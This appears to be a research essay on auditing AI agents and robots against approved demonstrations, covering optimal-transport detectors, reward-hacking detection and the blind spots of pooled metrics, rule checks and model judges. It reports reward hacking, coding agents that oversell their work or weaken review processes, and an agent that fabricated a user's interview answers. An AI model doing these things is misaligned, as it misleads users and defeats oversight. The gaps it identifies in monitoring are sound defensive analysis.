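Comparing actions can make a better gardener look much more suspicious than a hacking robot, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the safe robot spends 1 per cent of its time at the sprinkler and stays put with probability 0.9 when it is there. A hacking robot spends 95 per cent of its time at the sprinkler and always stays put, so its actions there differ from the safe robot's by ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, per step. A better gardener always picks the most useful action among the tomatoes, which the safe robot picks only half the time, so its actions there differ by ln 2, or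 about 0.69 nats, per step. Comparing states, however, puts the hacking robot at least 0.94 from the safe one in total variation, while the gardener may visit much the same places as the safe robot.

### Why the near-perfect scores need some caution

In the traffic, diabetes and pandemic simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues started training from the safe policy. Policies from early in training were therefore close to the safe one and likely to be harmless, while later policies had had time to move away from it and become harmful. A detector that only counted training steps might also have scored well. This problem affects both kinds of divergence, so comparing them is still informative, but the absolute scores may be higher than an auditor would get for an agent that never started from the reference policy.

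This may also explain why action distances did much better in the later study than in the earlier one. For the same parked-car hack, the mean action distances in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.98 for the KL divergence in the later study. Networks of different sizes can learn different harmless habits, and all of these add to the distance from a trusted network. An auditor who compares a new vendor's robot with human demonstrations has a problem closer to the earlier study's, which is harder.

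The hacks were also extreme. In the later experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy trained on the flawed traffic reward without a penalty had a true reward of −57.38 thousand, compared with −2.28 thousand for the base policy. For diabetes, the figures were −599.0 thousand and −72.6 thousand. A detector that can spot a gridlocked junction may still miss an agent that is 5 per cent more reckless than the approved one.

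The best detection results for occupancies don't support optimal transport in particular, because none of these AUROCs was obtained with it. Laidlaw and colleagues also wrote code for total variation and Wasserstein distances, but found them less stable than KL and report results only for KL. However, they were training agents against the distance, and a measure that is less stable in training may still work well on a fixed set of logs.

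The KL estimates came from a discriminator, so their quality depends on how well it separated the policies. In the diabetes simulator, the later version of the paper reports that the discriminator's output matched the exact log-ratio of the two occupancies well. However, the policy in that check had been trained to stay near the base policy, which is where a discriminator works best. Detection only requires the estimates to rank the hacking policies above the others, even if they are inaccurate for policies far from the base policy.

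### From detection to prevention

The later version, *Correlated Proxies*, is mainly about preventing reward hacking during training. It replaces the safe policy with a "base policy" and counts a trained policy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. It also argues for using chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence and adds a test on a language model.

The results depended heavily on how strong the penalty was. In the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues got a true reward of −53.39 thousand with one setting of the KL penalty on state-action occupancies, and −1.25 thousand when they doubled the penalty. When they made it another hundred times stronger, the reward was −2.14 thousand, close to the base policy's, because the agent could hardly depart from that policy. They could find the best setting because they could measure the true reward.

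An auditor has the same difficulty setting a threshold, and has no true reward to guide the choice. Even a distance measure with an AUROC near 1 might still flag an agent that has found a better way to do the job.

### FLOAT, a transport-based detector on real robots

FLOAT, the detector in Yu and colleagues' ARMADA system, is much more like the audit described here. It raises an alarm when a run's smallest transport cost to any demonstration exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

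Yu and colleagues tested it on a robot arm with four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. For each task, a person first recorded 50 demonstrations by remote control. The policy then ran in three stages of 30 trials, with further training between stages. In each trial, the objects started in random positions within an area of at most 80 by 80 cm.

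The label was task failure. An alarm at any point in a failed run counted as a correct detection, and a successful run counted as correct only if there was no alarm from start to finish. The accuracy is the average of the two rates:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\,(\text{share of failed runs with an alarm}+\text{share of successful runs without one}).$$

A detector that always raises an alarm, or never does, has an accuracy of 50 per cent, so 50 is guessing.

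The headline figure is an average of nearly 95 per cent over the four tasks. The table of results doesn't quite fit it:

| Detector | Hanging a mug | Pouring marbles |
|---|---|---|
| FLOAT | 80.21% | 94.52% |
| VIB-ILCtrl, another failure detector | 63.60% | 69.52% |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 51.52% | 64.89% |

Even if FLOAT had scored 100 per cent on the mango and the towel, these two results would limit its average to (80.21 + 94.52 + 100 + 100)/4, or 93.7 per cent, which is below the headline figure of 95 per cent. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the headline and the table may come from different sets of runs. The difference is small, but the figure for the mug is well below the headline, so an auditor planning for a new task should expect anything from 80 to 95 per cent.

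The threshold may account for some of the false alarms on the mug task. It is initially set at the 90th percentile of the distances of successful runs, so roughly 10 per cent of good runs should raise an alarm, but the measured rate was 17.54 per cent. Chance variation in a small calibration set could easily explain the difference. For example, if the threshold is the second-highest distance among 15 successful runs, there is about a 23 per cent chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 17.54 per cent.

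### Late alarms

Some of FLOAT's alarms came late. The scores don't reflect this, because an alarm counts as a detection even if it comes after the failure, such as a mug hitting the floor.

A detector that averages its scores over the run so far will often react slowly. Suppose ordinary steps score 1, failing steps score 5 and the threshold is 1.5. After 100 ordinary steps, it takes 15 failing steps to raise the average above the threshold, and after 300 it takes 43. The detector therefore gets slower the longer a run has gone well, and a brief failure near the end may never trigger it. This matters less to an auditor who reads complete logs than to an operator who wants to stop the robot.

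Yu and colleagues built a working system, ARMADA, around the FLOAT detector. The robots run by themselves until FLOAT raises an alarm to call a person. Over three rounds, success rates rose by 25.9 per cent on average, more than four times the improvement with Sirius, an earlier system in which people watch the robots full time. But ARMADA also moves the robot back to an earlier step so that a person can reset the scene, which probably improved the training data. The gain is good evidence that the system is useful, but little evidence of how accurate the detector is.

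ARMADA records a run as a success if it reaches the length of the longest demonstration without an alarm. An auditor shouldn't copy this shortcut because, unless somebody notices, a failure that the detector missed could be counted among the successful runs used to set the threshold, making the next similar failure harder to detect.

### Is transport necessary?

Computing a transport plan takes more work than finding the nearest demonstrated state, but it seems to have helped a lot on the mug task, since the nearest-neighbour detector was hardly better than guessing there.

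One likely reason is that transport can detect a stalled robot that a nearest-neighbour score misses. Suppose that hanging a mug has five stages, numbered 0 to 4: approach, grasp, lift, carry and hang. A demonstration spends one step in each. A robot stuck at the grasp for all five steps never leaves a state that the demonstration contains, so its nearest-neighbour score is zero. Transport has to match those five identical steps to all five stages. If distance is the number of stages between two states, the transport cost is (1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/5 = 1.4.

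The same property causes false alarms. Suppose another robot fumbles the grasp for six steps but completes each of the other stages in one step and gets the mug onto its holder. The nearest-neighbour score is again zero, but the transport cost is 0.7. FLOAT similarly raised a false alarm for a slow grasp. An auditor who lowers the threshold to catch robots that have nearly stalled will also flag more robots that are only slow.

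*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (first version June 2025) seems at first to contradict the robot results. It compares four ways of turning demonstrations into rewards for training. Two use transport plans, one of them restricted to matches between nearby time steps. The other two reward each state for its closeness to the nearest demonstrated state, without computing a plan. One of these searches all the demonstrated states, and the other searches only the corresponding part of the demonstration.

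| Reward for each step | Average score on 23 offline datasets | Average success on 9 online tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 51.5 | 43.5% |
| Transport between nearby times | 53.0 | 50.0% |
| Nearest demonstrated state | 52.7 | 0% |
| Nearest state in the corresponding part | 53.3 | 45.9% |

The offline agents learned from a fixed collection of recorded runs, using an algorithm called IQL. For comparison, agents trained on the true reward averaged 54.2. The nearest-state reward did slightly better than ordinary transport overall, but on one dataset for a hopping robot it scored 82.67, compared with 105.45 for transport. With a stronger learning algorithm, all four rewards gave almost the same result on the nine datasets of simulated walking and running.

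The nearest-state reward failed completely for the online agents, which had to collect their own experience. According to the paper, it failed because it rewards an agent for being close to some demonstrated state, even at the wrong phase of the task. A robot arm can wait near the starting position and be rewarded at every step, just as the stalled robot got a perfect nearest-neighbour score.

The difference probably arises because an online agent tries to increase the reward and so finds states where the reward is wrong. The offline runs already existed, so the agents that produced them could not exploit the reward. An auditor's logs are also fixed, which favours the less compute-intensive nearest-neighbour score, but robots often fail by stalling even when they aren't rewarded for it. The nearest-neighbour score is a reasonable first pass for finding strange single states, as long as the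 auditor also checks whether episodes finished.

Time constraints helped training in both settings, but they assume the agent moves at about the demonstrator's speed. In an audit, this assumption would make the slow-grasp problem worse.

The number of demonstrations also matters. When *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* increased it from 1 to 20, training results got worse for ordinary transport and the nearest-state reward, but not for the two rewards with time constraints. Like FLOAT, the method kept the best match among the demonstrations. More demonstrations give every run, good or bad, more chances to match one closely, which is a good reason to repeat the tests with known bad episodes whenever the reference set grows.

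### STAC and FAIL-Detect

Yu and colleagues also compared FLOAT with two detectors that don't match runs to demonstrations.

STAC, by Agia and co-authors (2024), checks whether a robot's consecutive predictions of its own actions agree. The robot in these tests predicts eight actions at a time, and consecutive predictions overlap. STAC measures the statistical distance between the two predictions for the overlapping steps and raises an alarm if it exceeds a fixed threshold. This should work well for a robot that wavers between the left and right side of a mug, but it could miss one that consistently reaches for the wrong mug, because its predictions would agree. An auditor could use STAC only if the logs included the predictions or the vendor allowed queries to the policy.

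*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* presents FAIL-Detect, the source of the other detector, logpZO. logpZO scores how unusual a new state is, using a model trained on the embeddings of successful runs.

In tests by Yu and colleagues, FLOAT's accuracy was more than 20 per cent higher than STAC's. The logpZO detector raised alarms in most of the successful runs. Yu and colleagues suspect that it relied on runs being independent and similarly distributed, which was unrealistic because the starting positions varied. They also tried raising an alarm whenever either FLOAT or STAC did, and this was about as accurate as FLOAT alone. Including STAC can only add alarms, so it seems either to have found few failures that FLOAT missed or to have added about as many false alarms as detections.

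FLOAT's developers ran these comparisons and set up the competing detectors. A low score for logpZO may reflect the amount of training data or the settings as much as the method. The ranking would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the comparisons with the same robot and runs.

### What counted as bad

An auditor wants to find unsafe episodes, but these studies mostly labelled episodes by other criteria. Yu and colleagues counted a run as bad if the robot failed at its task. By that standard, a robot that swung the mug past someone's face before hanging it up would succeed, and one that gently put it down in the wrong place would fail.

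The simulated studies used low true reward as a stand-in for harm, but how closely the two match depends on how the designers defined the reward. The pandemic policies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* could be problematic because their restrictions were politically damaging, even if they kept intensive care usage low. In *Correlated Proxies*, the language model's "true" reward came from a larger reward model, which the researchers found a policy could also exploit with enough training. Reward can also miss harm entirely, as it did for the walking robots in *SafeDICE*.

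The diabetes simulator comes closest to providing a label for harm, but that label depends on which reward a study treats as the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues used the patient's health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the flawed one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* did nearly the reverse, with health risk as the flawed reward and the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, as the true one. A policy that gives more insulin to keep the patient safe could therefore be good by one study's label and bad by the other's, even though its distance from any given reference policy would be the same in both.

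## Unsafe behaviour that leaves the state statistics unchanged

Most of the bad agents in those tests ended up in unusual states, such as a junction with cars parked on the ramp, so comparing states worked well. But an agent can do serious harm while visiting the same states as the demonstrators, equally often. More data or a better solver won't help in these cases, because the description of the states or the pooling of episodes has already removed the evidence.

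### Harm that the recorded state leaves out

Suppose a warehouse robot logs only the name of each waypoint, once per arrival. The approved robot passes a worker at 0.5 m/s, while the deployed robot takes the same route but passes the worker at 2 m/s. Both logs contain the same waypoints equally often, so their state histograms are zero distance apart under any distance metric.

This is called state aliasing, which means that situations with an important difference have the same record. Let h̄(s) be the average harm over all the situations that the log records as s. If the logs and the reference have the same state distribution p, the extra harm per record is

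$$\sum_s p(s)\left(\bar h_{\text{logs}}(s)-\bar h_{\text{ref}}(s)\right).$$

Suppose a tenth of the records, for both the agent and the demonstrators, come from beside a worker, where a fast pass does harm 1 and a slow one does none. If the agent always passes fast and the demonstrators always pass slowly, the agent does 0.10 more harm per record on average, even though the distance between the two state distributions is zero. The guarantees based on total variation and Wasserstein distance don't apply here, because they hold only if harm depends on nothing but the recorded state.

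Logging at fixed intervals can make the violation look like an improvement. If the robot writes a record every second, it logs 8 records along a 4 m stretch beside the worker at 0.5 m/s, but only 2 at 2 m/s. If the rest of the delivery takes 192 seconds, the share of time spent near the worker falls from 4 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Logging speed is the obvious fix. If the logs include actions, the auditor can compare state-action occupancies instead. When the approved robot always brakes beside workers and the deployed one never does, these occupancies differ by 0.10 in total variation. Sometimes the auditor can also infer the missing variable. For example, a robot that covers 4 m in 2 seconds must have averaged 2 m/s.

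Old logs will still lack any newly added field, so someone has to record the demonstrations again to include it. The auditor also has to know which variable is missing.

Learned embeddings can cause aliasing too. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, trained simulated robot arms to match two demonstration videos. In one task, an arm that was supposed to put a brown block into a hole learned to make the right movement without picking up the block. Fu and colleagues mainly blame the block's colour, which was so close to the table's that the image network sometimes failed to detect the block. An auditor who used the same network might well approve these runs.

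### Harm in the order of steps

Suppose a purchasing agent's recorded state is just the current step. The approved episode is request, approval, payment. The deployed agent pays before anyone approves, so its episode is request, payment, approval. Each state takes up a third of both episodes, so the optimal plan matches each state with itself and the total distance is zero.

In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two agents that visit the same subgoals, one clockwise, as in the demonstration, and the other anticlockwise. Both get the same transport score.

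Zhu and colleagues point out that an auditor can encode the order of states in the things being compared, in the ground cost, or in the moves that the transport plan allows.

The easiest change to the audit is often to compare pairs of successive states instead of individual states. The approved episode contains the pairs request–approval and approval–payment, while the other contains request–payment and payment–approval. The episodes share no pairs, so the total variation distance between them rises from 0 for individual states to 1 for pairs.

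But pairs only cover neighbouring steps. Suppose the agent's software returns to a menu after every action:

- Approved: menu, approval, menu, payment, menu
- Violation: menu, payment, menu, approval, menu

Both episodes contain the pairs menu–approval, approval–menu, menu–payment and payment–menu once each, so the distance is zero again. Comparing states two steps apart would distinguish the episodes, because approval comes two steps before payment in only one.

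Bobrin and colleagues build such a comparison into the ground cost. For logged states x and reference states y, they use

$$C_{ij}=\lVert\psi(x_i)-\psi(y_j)\rVert^2+\lVert\psi(x_{i+k})-\psi(y_{j+k})\rVert^2,$$

where ψ turns a state into an embedding and k is the number of steps to look ahead. (Near the end of an episode, they use its last state.) An auditor has to choose k without knowing how far apart the important steps will be. Longer sequences cover more cases but need far more data. With 42 activities, as in the purchasing log that Pal and Bhattacharya studied, there are 1,764 possible pairs and 74,088 possible triples.

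**Including history in the state**, such as the approvals given so far, works however long the gap between the relevant steps. A slow agent isn't penalised, because waiting doesn't change its approvals. But somebody must know in advance that approvals matter.

**Including time in the state** requires no such knowledge. Suppose different steps are 1 apart, and each position of difference in the episode adds w to the distance, with w at most 1. The early payment then has a distance of 2w/3. However, a harmless delay also moves later steps away from their counterparts.

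### Restricting the transport plan

Temporal optimal transport restricts which steps the plan can match. In the version by Fu and colleagues, called TemporalOT, step i of a run can match step j of the demonstration only if

$$|i-j|\le k_m,$$

where k_m is the width of the window on each side. In Sinkhorn's algorithm, the method sets the kernel to zero outside the window, so no mass can move there. It also compares short stretches instead of single states, by averaging the costs of a few successive steps.

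With a window of zero, the early payment is matched with the approval, and the late approval with the payment. If the distance between different steps is 1, the overall distance is 2/3. With a window of 1, the payment at step 2 can match the payment at step 3, and the overall distance returns to zero. To detect a swap, the auditor therefore needs a window narrower than the gap between the swapped steps. Fu and colleagues used a window of 10 in tasks of 125 or 175 steps, so the window alone would let two steps up to 10 apart swap places without increasing the distance.

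Restoring the order of states helped a lot in training. Across nine simulated tasks, TemporalOT agents succeeded 61.1 per cent of the time, while agents trained with ordinary transport succeeded 27.8 or 35.5 per cent of the time, depending on how much weight later rewards had.

A narrow time window penalises safe delays. Suppose an approved robot leaves its dock at once, drives 10 m out and 10 m back at 1 m per step, and then rests for the last five of 25 recorded steps. The deployed robot waits five steps for a worker to move, then drives the same route. Both robots spend the same share of time at each position, so the ordinary transport distance between them is zero. With a window of zero, the distance is 3.52 m, because the second robot is always five steps behind. The distance returns to zero only if the window extends at least 19 steps on each side, which hardly restricts the matching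 in a 25-step episode.

Fu and colleagues tested how a difference in speed affects success by keeping only every second, third or fourth step of the demonstrations. In a basketball task, the success rate fell from 94.4 per cent to 91.8, 77.2 and 43.8 per cent, respectively. Part of the drop may come from the discarded steps, since they can include an important moment.

Segment matching, one of the methods in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, accounts for the order of states with less computation. It divides the demonstration into as many consecutive parts as the run has steps, and compares each step with its own part. For 1,000-step episodes, this takes about a thousand comparisons instead of a million. But if the run is longer than the demonstration, the method compares each step with the demonstrated state at the same time step, and all the extra steps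 with the final state. A robot that did the task carefully at half speed would therefore look wrong for most of its run.

### Checking order without assuming speed

Dynamic time warping, an older method from speech recognition, stretches and compresses time without changing the order of events. This lets it tolerate slow runs, but Huey and colleagues show that it also tolerates stalled ones. A run can wait at one subgoal until its last few steps and still score the same as a run that completes every subgoal.

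Their own method, ORCA, calculates how well a run has covered the demonstrated steps in the right order. Let P(t,j), between 0 and 1, measure how closely the run's state at time t resembles step j of the demonstration. The coverage of the first j steps by time t is

$$C_{t,j}=\max\{C_{t-1,j},\;C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\}.$$

The first term keeps any coverage the run already has. The second term credits step j only in proportion to the coverage of the earlier steps.

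Suppose P is 1 for the same kind of step and 0.1 for a different kind. The approved purchase has a final coverage of 1. The early payment has a coverage of 0.1, because the agent paid before the approval and did not pay again after it. Waiting does not reduce coverage, so an agent that waits three steps before asking for approval still gets 1.

Coverage also has a serious gap. In the episode request, payment, approval, payment, the agent pays twice, the first time without approval. Coverage is still 1 because the second payment completes the required order. Ordinary total variation from the approved episode is about 0.17, because payments make up half the steps instead of a third. It's therefore sensible to compute both coverage and total variation.

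ORCA did much better than the other methods when the demonstration's pace was uneven. Huey and colleagues kept the first fifth of each demonstration at normal speed and sped up the rest by five to ten times. ORCA agents averaged 50 per cent of the expert's return over ten tasks, compared with 11 per cent for TemporalOT, 4 per cent for ordinary transport and 1 per cent for time warping. Like the other training results, these don't measure how well the score would detect harm.

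### Harm hidden by pooling episodes

Suppose one robot checks two storerooms for gas leaks each night. In every approved episode, it spends half the night in each room. The deployed robot picks one room at random and stays there until morning, so the other room goes unchecked.

Over many nights, the deployed robot also spends half its time in each room, so the pooled distance is zero. Each single night is 0.5 from the reference in total variation. Pooling can only hide differences of this kind, never create them. If p_e and q_e are the state distributions of matched logged and reference episodes, and there are E of each, then

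$$\mathrm{TV}\!\left(\frac1E\sum_e p_e,\;\frac1E\sum_e q_e\right)\le\frac1E\sum_e\mathrm{TV}(p_e,q_e).$$

Comparing each episode with the pooled demonstrations would detect the missed rooms, but it would also flag ordinary deliveries in the warehouse with two aisles. The auditor can handle both cases by using optimal transport to match the set of logged episodes with the set of demonstrations. The ground cost of matching an episode with a demonstration is the distance between their state distributions.

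| Demonstrations | Deployment | Pooled distance | Transport between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode splits its time between A and B | Half the episodes stay in A, half in B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half stay in A, half in B | Half stay in A, half in B | 0 | 0 |
| Half stay in A, half in B | All stay in A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Comparing every logged episode with every demonstration takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 logged episodes and 500 demonstrations, the auditor must first compute 5 million distances. Zhu and colleagues list large-scale transport between whole trajectories as an open problem. Short episodes also have noisy histograms, so the auditor has to set the threshold from approved episodes of similar length.

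### A pricing study in which closer matches earned less

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, tested whether a close match means a good policy. They used a hotel-pricing simulator with an approved benchmark policy and a faulty one that always charged the same price. Several automatic editors tried to repair the faulty policy using summaries of how its prices differed from the benchmark's in 12 regions, defined by time, rooms left and market conditions. The editors did not receive the policy's revenue or the benchmark's price in any particular state.

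One editor was a language model, another copied the summaries mechanically into the price table, and three searched through possible edits. Zhu and Chang then ran each repaired policy on 5,000 new episodes. They measured differences in prices, which are actions, rather than in states. Their distance is twice total variation, so the values below are half of theirs.

| Policy | Revenue per available room | Pooled distance | Average distance per episode | Distance in the benchmark's states |
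|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty policy | 102.75 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Mechanical copy | 107.90 | 0.243 | 0.343 | 0.554 |
| Language model | 108.47 | 0.133 | 0.305 | 0.599 |
| Tree search | 98.91 | 0.107 | 0.383 | 0.164 |
| Guided search | 99.70 | 0.037 | 0.373 | 0.211 |
| Random search | 93.90 | 0.045 | 0.442 | 0.340 |

The three searches came closest to the benchmark's pooled prices, but they earned less than the policy they were meant to repair. An auditor who looked only at the distance from those pooled prices would have preferred all three to the language model's repair.

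Suppose a hotel has equally many busy and quiet nights, and should charge $200 on busy nights and $100 on quiet ones. A policy that does the reverse has the same overall mix of prices, so the pooled distance is 0 even though the distance on every single night is 1. The hotel sells out cheaply on busy nights and has empty rooms on quiet ones.

Distance per episode was more useful, because it ranked the five repaired policies in exactly the order of their revenue. But the faulty policy was further from the benchmark than any of them and still earned more than the three searches, so even this distance was not a reliable sign of whether a repair had improved the policy.

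The last column measures prices in the states that the benchmark visited, separately for each of the 12 regions. Tree search did best on this measure and still earned little. Each region covered 750 of the table's 9,000 cells on average, so a policy could have the right mix of prices within a region but assign them to the wrong cells. Optimal transport didn't help either. With a ground cost in dollars, tree search's pooled prices were still closer to the benchmark's than the language model's were, at 3.66 against 6.05.

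This is strong evidence against certifying an agent on a pooled distance, although it comes from one simulator, the benchmark isn't necessarily optimal, and lost revenue isn't the same as danger. Revenue isn't enough to certify an agent either, because a hotel earns $100 per available room whether it sells every room for $100 or half of them for $200. *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (2026) describes policies that pass a revenue test but fill too many rooms, charge too little or use a distorted mix of prices, and it compares price histograms to detect them.

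### Harm that depends on who is asking

Suppose a company's agent is allowed to export customer records for billing staff but not for sales staff, and each group starts half the sessions. In the demonstrations, exports make up 20 per cent of the steps in billing sessions and none in sales sessions. The deployed agent instead exports records only for sales staff, at the same rate. Exports are 10 per cent of all steps in both the demonstrations and the deployment, so the distance between their state distributions is zero unless the state includes the user's role.

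A conditional comparison fixes this by matching sessions by role, in the same way as by task. Here, the difference is 0.20 in each group, so the average is also 0.20. The role should come from the login system, because the agent may have misread it or believed a user's false claim.

Putting the role into the state gives the same total variation, but only if the mix of users hasn't changed.

Some permissions depend on the user's relation to the file rather than on the user's role. A doctor may open her own patients' files but not a colleague's, so the log needs a field for that relation. If a permission can expire during an episode, the auditor has to group single steps instead of whole episodes. Dividing the demonstrations this finely quickly leaves few in each group. With 20 roles and 10 kinds of task, 500 demonstrations leave an average of 2.5 for each combination.

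Zhu and Chang tested what happens when an editor loses the link between behaviour and context. They gave the language model the same kind of price summaries but attached them to the wrong regions. The repaired policy's pooled distance was 0.147, nearly as good as the 0.133 with correct summaries, but revenue fell from 108.47 to 94.30. The test with shuffled summaries used 200 calls to the model instead of 2,500, so the smaller search could explain part of the gap.

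### What explicit rules add

An auditor who knows in advance what must not happen could catch all four violations with explicit rules:

| Violation | Rule | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pass beside a worker | At most 0.6 m/s within 2 m of a person | Speed and distance to the nearest person |
| Payment before approval | Every payment follows an approval of the same request | The request's number at both steps |
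| Unchecked storeroom | The robot visits each room at least every two hours | Location and time |
| Export for sales staff | Only billing staff receive exports | The user's role |

The program reads each episode from start to finish and stores what it needs to check the rule, such as the requests approved so far. It needs no demonstrations, and it gives a violation the same weight whether violations occur once in ten steps or once in a million.

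Some rules have to cover a stretch of time, so *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* labels whole or partial episodes, rather than single states, as safe or unsafe. Suppose a robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s but may not average more than 1 m/s over ten seconds. If it drives at 1.4 m/s for eight seconds and 0.2 m/s for two, both speeds are allowed, but its average of 1.16 m/s is too high.

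Rules don't cover cases that the people who wrote them didn't foresee, and an agent can obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Suppose payments over $1,000 need approval. An agent could pay a $10,000 bill without approval, and without breaking the rule, by splitting it into ten payments of $1,000. Measuring the distance between the agent's visited states and the approved demonstrations would probably catch this, because payments would make up 10 of 11 steps instead of 1 of 3, a total variation distance of about 0.58.

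### What a model can find by reading transcripts

A language model can read a whole transcript and judge whether the agent's claims fit what it did, a check that is hard to express as a rule. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used this method on 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It looked for "overselling", in which an agent makes its work sound better or more thoroughly checked than it is, and "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a review process without permission.

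The judge, Claude Opus 5, followed a written procedure for each behaviour. For overselling, it collected the agent's claims, looked for evidence in the tool outputs, and checked whether a reasonable user would be misled. It could mark a verdict as a "tough call" if repeated judgements would split about evenly. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued the opposite case for every session marked severe and decided whether to overturn the verdict.

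In SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9 per cent and severe overselling in 1.8 per cent. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent.

One of these cases shows why a distance between visited and approved states could miss unsafe behaviour. An agent was supposed to interview a user about a software project and record the answers. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls came back empty. The agent invented the user's choices, wrote them into a file and committed it to the project. A log of tool names would show sixteen questions followed by a written file, just as it would for a real interview.

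Model judges can also miss unsafe behaviour. Transluce's judge looked for two kinds of misconduct, so it might not detect a third. The second model read only sessions already marked severe, so it could remove false alarms but not recover missed cases. A judge that reads one session at a time can also miss a pattern across sessions. If a purchasing agent starts sending nine orders in ten to the same supplier, each order may have a plausible explanation, but the pooled distance would show the change.

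Some companies already run such judges on live agents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page in its developer documentation, describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The review runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action may be complete before the system raises an alarm. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that a flag only means someone should review the actions. The system doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of the company's older interfaces, so an auditor who finds no alerts should check which interface the agent used.

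Running rules and a judge on the same episodes also gives a rough estimate of how many unsafe episodes both have missed. Suppose the rules find 20 unsafe episodes, the judge finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The judge has found 12 of the rules' 20, or 60 per cent. If it finds the same share of all unsafe episodes, there are about 30/0.6 = 50 of them, and 12 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because some episodes are hard for both methods to detect. For example, neither would find the robot that sped past a worker if the log left out its speed.

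## Rare and hidden behaviour that the logs do not show

Even when the log records an unsafe step correctly, averaging can hide it. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 deliveries of 200 steps each, and in one of them a robot spends a single step pressed against a worker. That step is one of 200,000 recorded states, so it shifts the pooled histogram by at most 0.000005 in total variation. In the four-location warehouse, two samples of 200,000 independent states from the same robot would differ by about 0.0016 by chance, over 300 times as much. This sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so at the same accident rate the fleet would have to make about 100 million deliveries before the noise was as small as the shift.

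The pooled distance barely changes even when dangerous states carry an extra penalty. With a penalty of 240 m, the step adds 1.2 m to the distance of its own episode but only 0.0012 m to the pooled distance.

### Scoring the worst moments

The auditor can score each episode by its highest state score instead of its average. The transport plan already gives every logged state a score, and ordinary steps don't dilute the highest one. If the demonstrations never enter a dangerous state, a single dangerous step scores at least 240 m, whether the episode has 200 steps or 2,000. A score of 240 m would add only 0.12 m to the average over 2,000 steps.

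However, longer episodes are more likely to have a high maximum score by chance. If each harmless step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 30 m, about 2 per cent of 200-step episodes will contain one, compared with 18 per cent of 2,000-step episodes. This is another reason to set the threshold from approved episodes of similar length.

A single faulty position reading can also produce a very high maximum score. The fifth-highest score in each episode is barely affected by faults that last four steps or fewer, but it can also miss collisions that are just as brief. Both scores will miss a hazard if the ground cost assigns it only a small distance from the approved states.

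### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Often the logs contain no disasters at all, and the auditor has to decide how reassuring that is. If disasters happen independently with probability p per episode, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

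This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication, and stated it for samples larger than 30.

After 1,000 clean deliveries, the rate of disasters could still be as high as 1 in 333, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean deliveries, or about 46,000 for 99 per cent confidence. In the imaginary March audit, reviewers read 50 randomly chosen deliveries out of 9,600 and found none unsafe. At 95 per cent confidence, the unsafe rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, or about 560 deliveries.

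The number n counts only the episodes that somebody checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that whenever a study reports zero events, readers ask how thorough its detection methods were. If a check catches only a fraction s of disasters, the bound on the disaster rate is about 3/(sn). Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 38,000 clean episodes if the check catches 78 per cent of disasters, and 150,000 if it catches 20 per cent.

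Episodes also have to be independent. If a wet floor or a bad software update makes every delivery in a shift dangerous, 30,000 deliveries over 300 shifts count as only 300 observations. The auditor can then rule out only a rate of dangerous shifts above 1 per cent.

The rule also works for subsets of the data. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, mentions applying it to age and gender subgroups. If only 300 of 30,000 clean deliveries took place at night, the upper bound for night deliveries is 1 per cent, and the daytime deliveries do not lower it.

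An upper bound on the disaster rate is a poor estimate of the actual rate. If a fleet has made 300 clean deliveries in each of 20 conditions, a planner who treats each 1 per cent bound as the actual rate will expect 60 disasters in the next 6,000 deliveries. But the 6,000 clean deliveries together rule out an average rate above 0.05 per cent, and even at that rate the planner should expect only three.

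*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can lead to worse decisions later. It recommends a Bayesian calculation, which combines the data with a prior, a stated belief about the rate. The choice of prior matters when no events have been observed. After 300 episodes without an event, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.33 per cent, while Jeffreys' prior, also common among people who claim no prior knowledge, gives 0.17 per cent. The paper therefore favours priors based on real information, such as the accident record of similar robots.

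### Conditions missing from the logs

None of these bounds covers conditions that the logs don't contain. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include little snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip.

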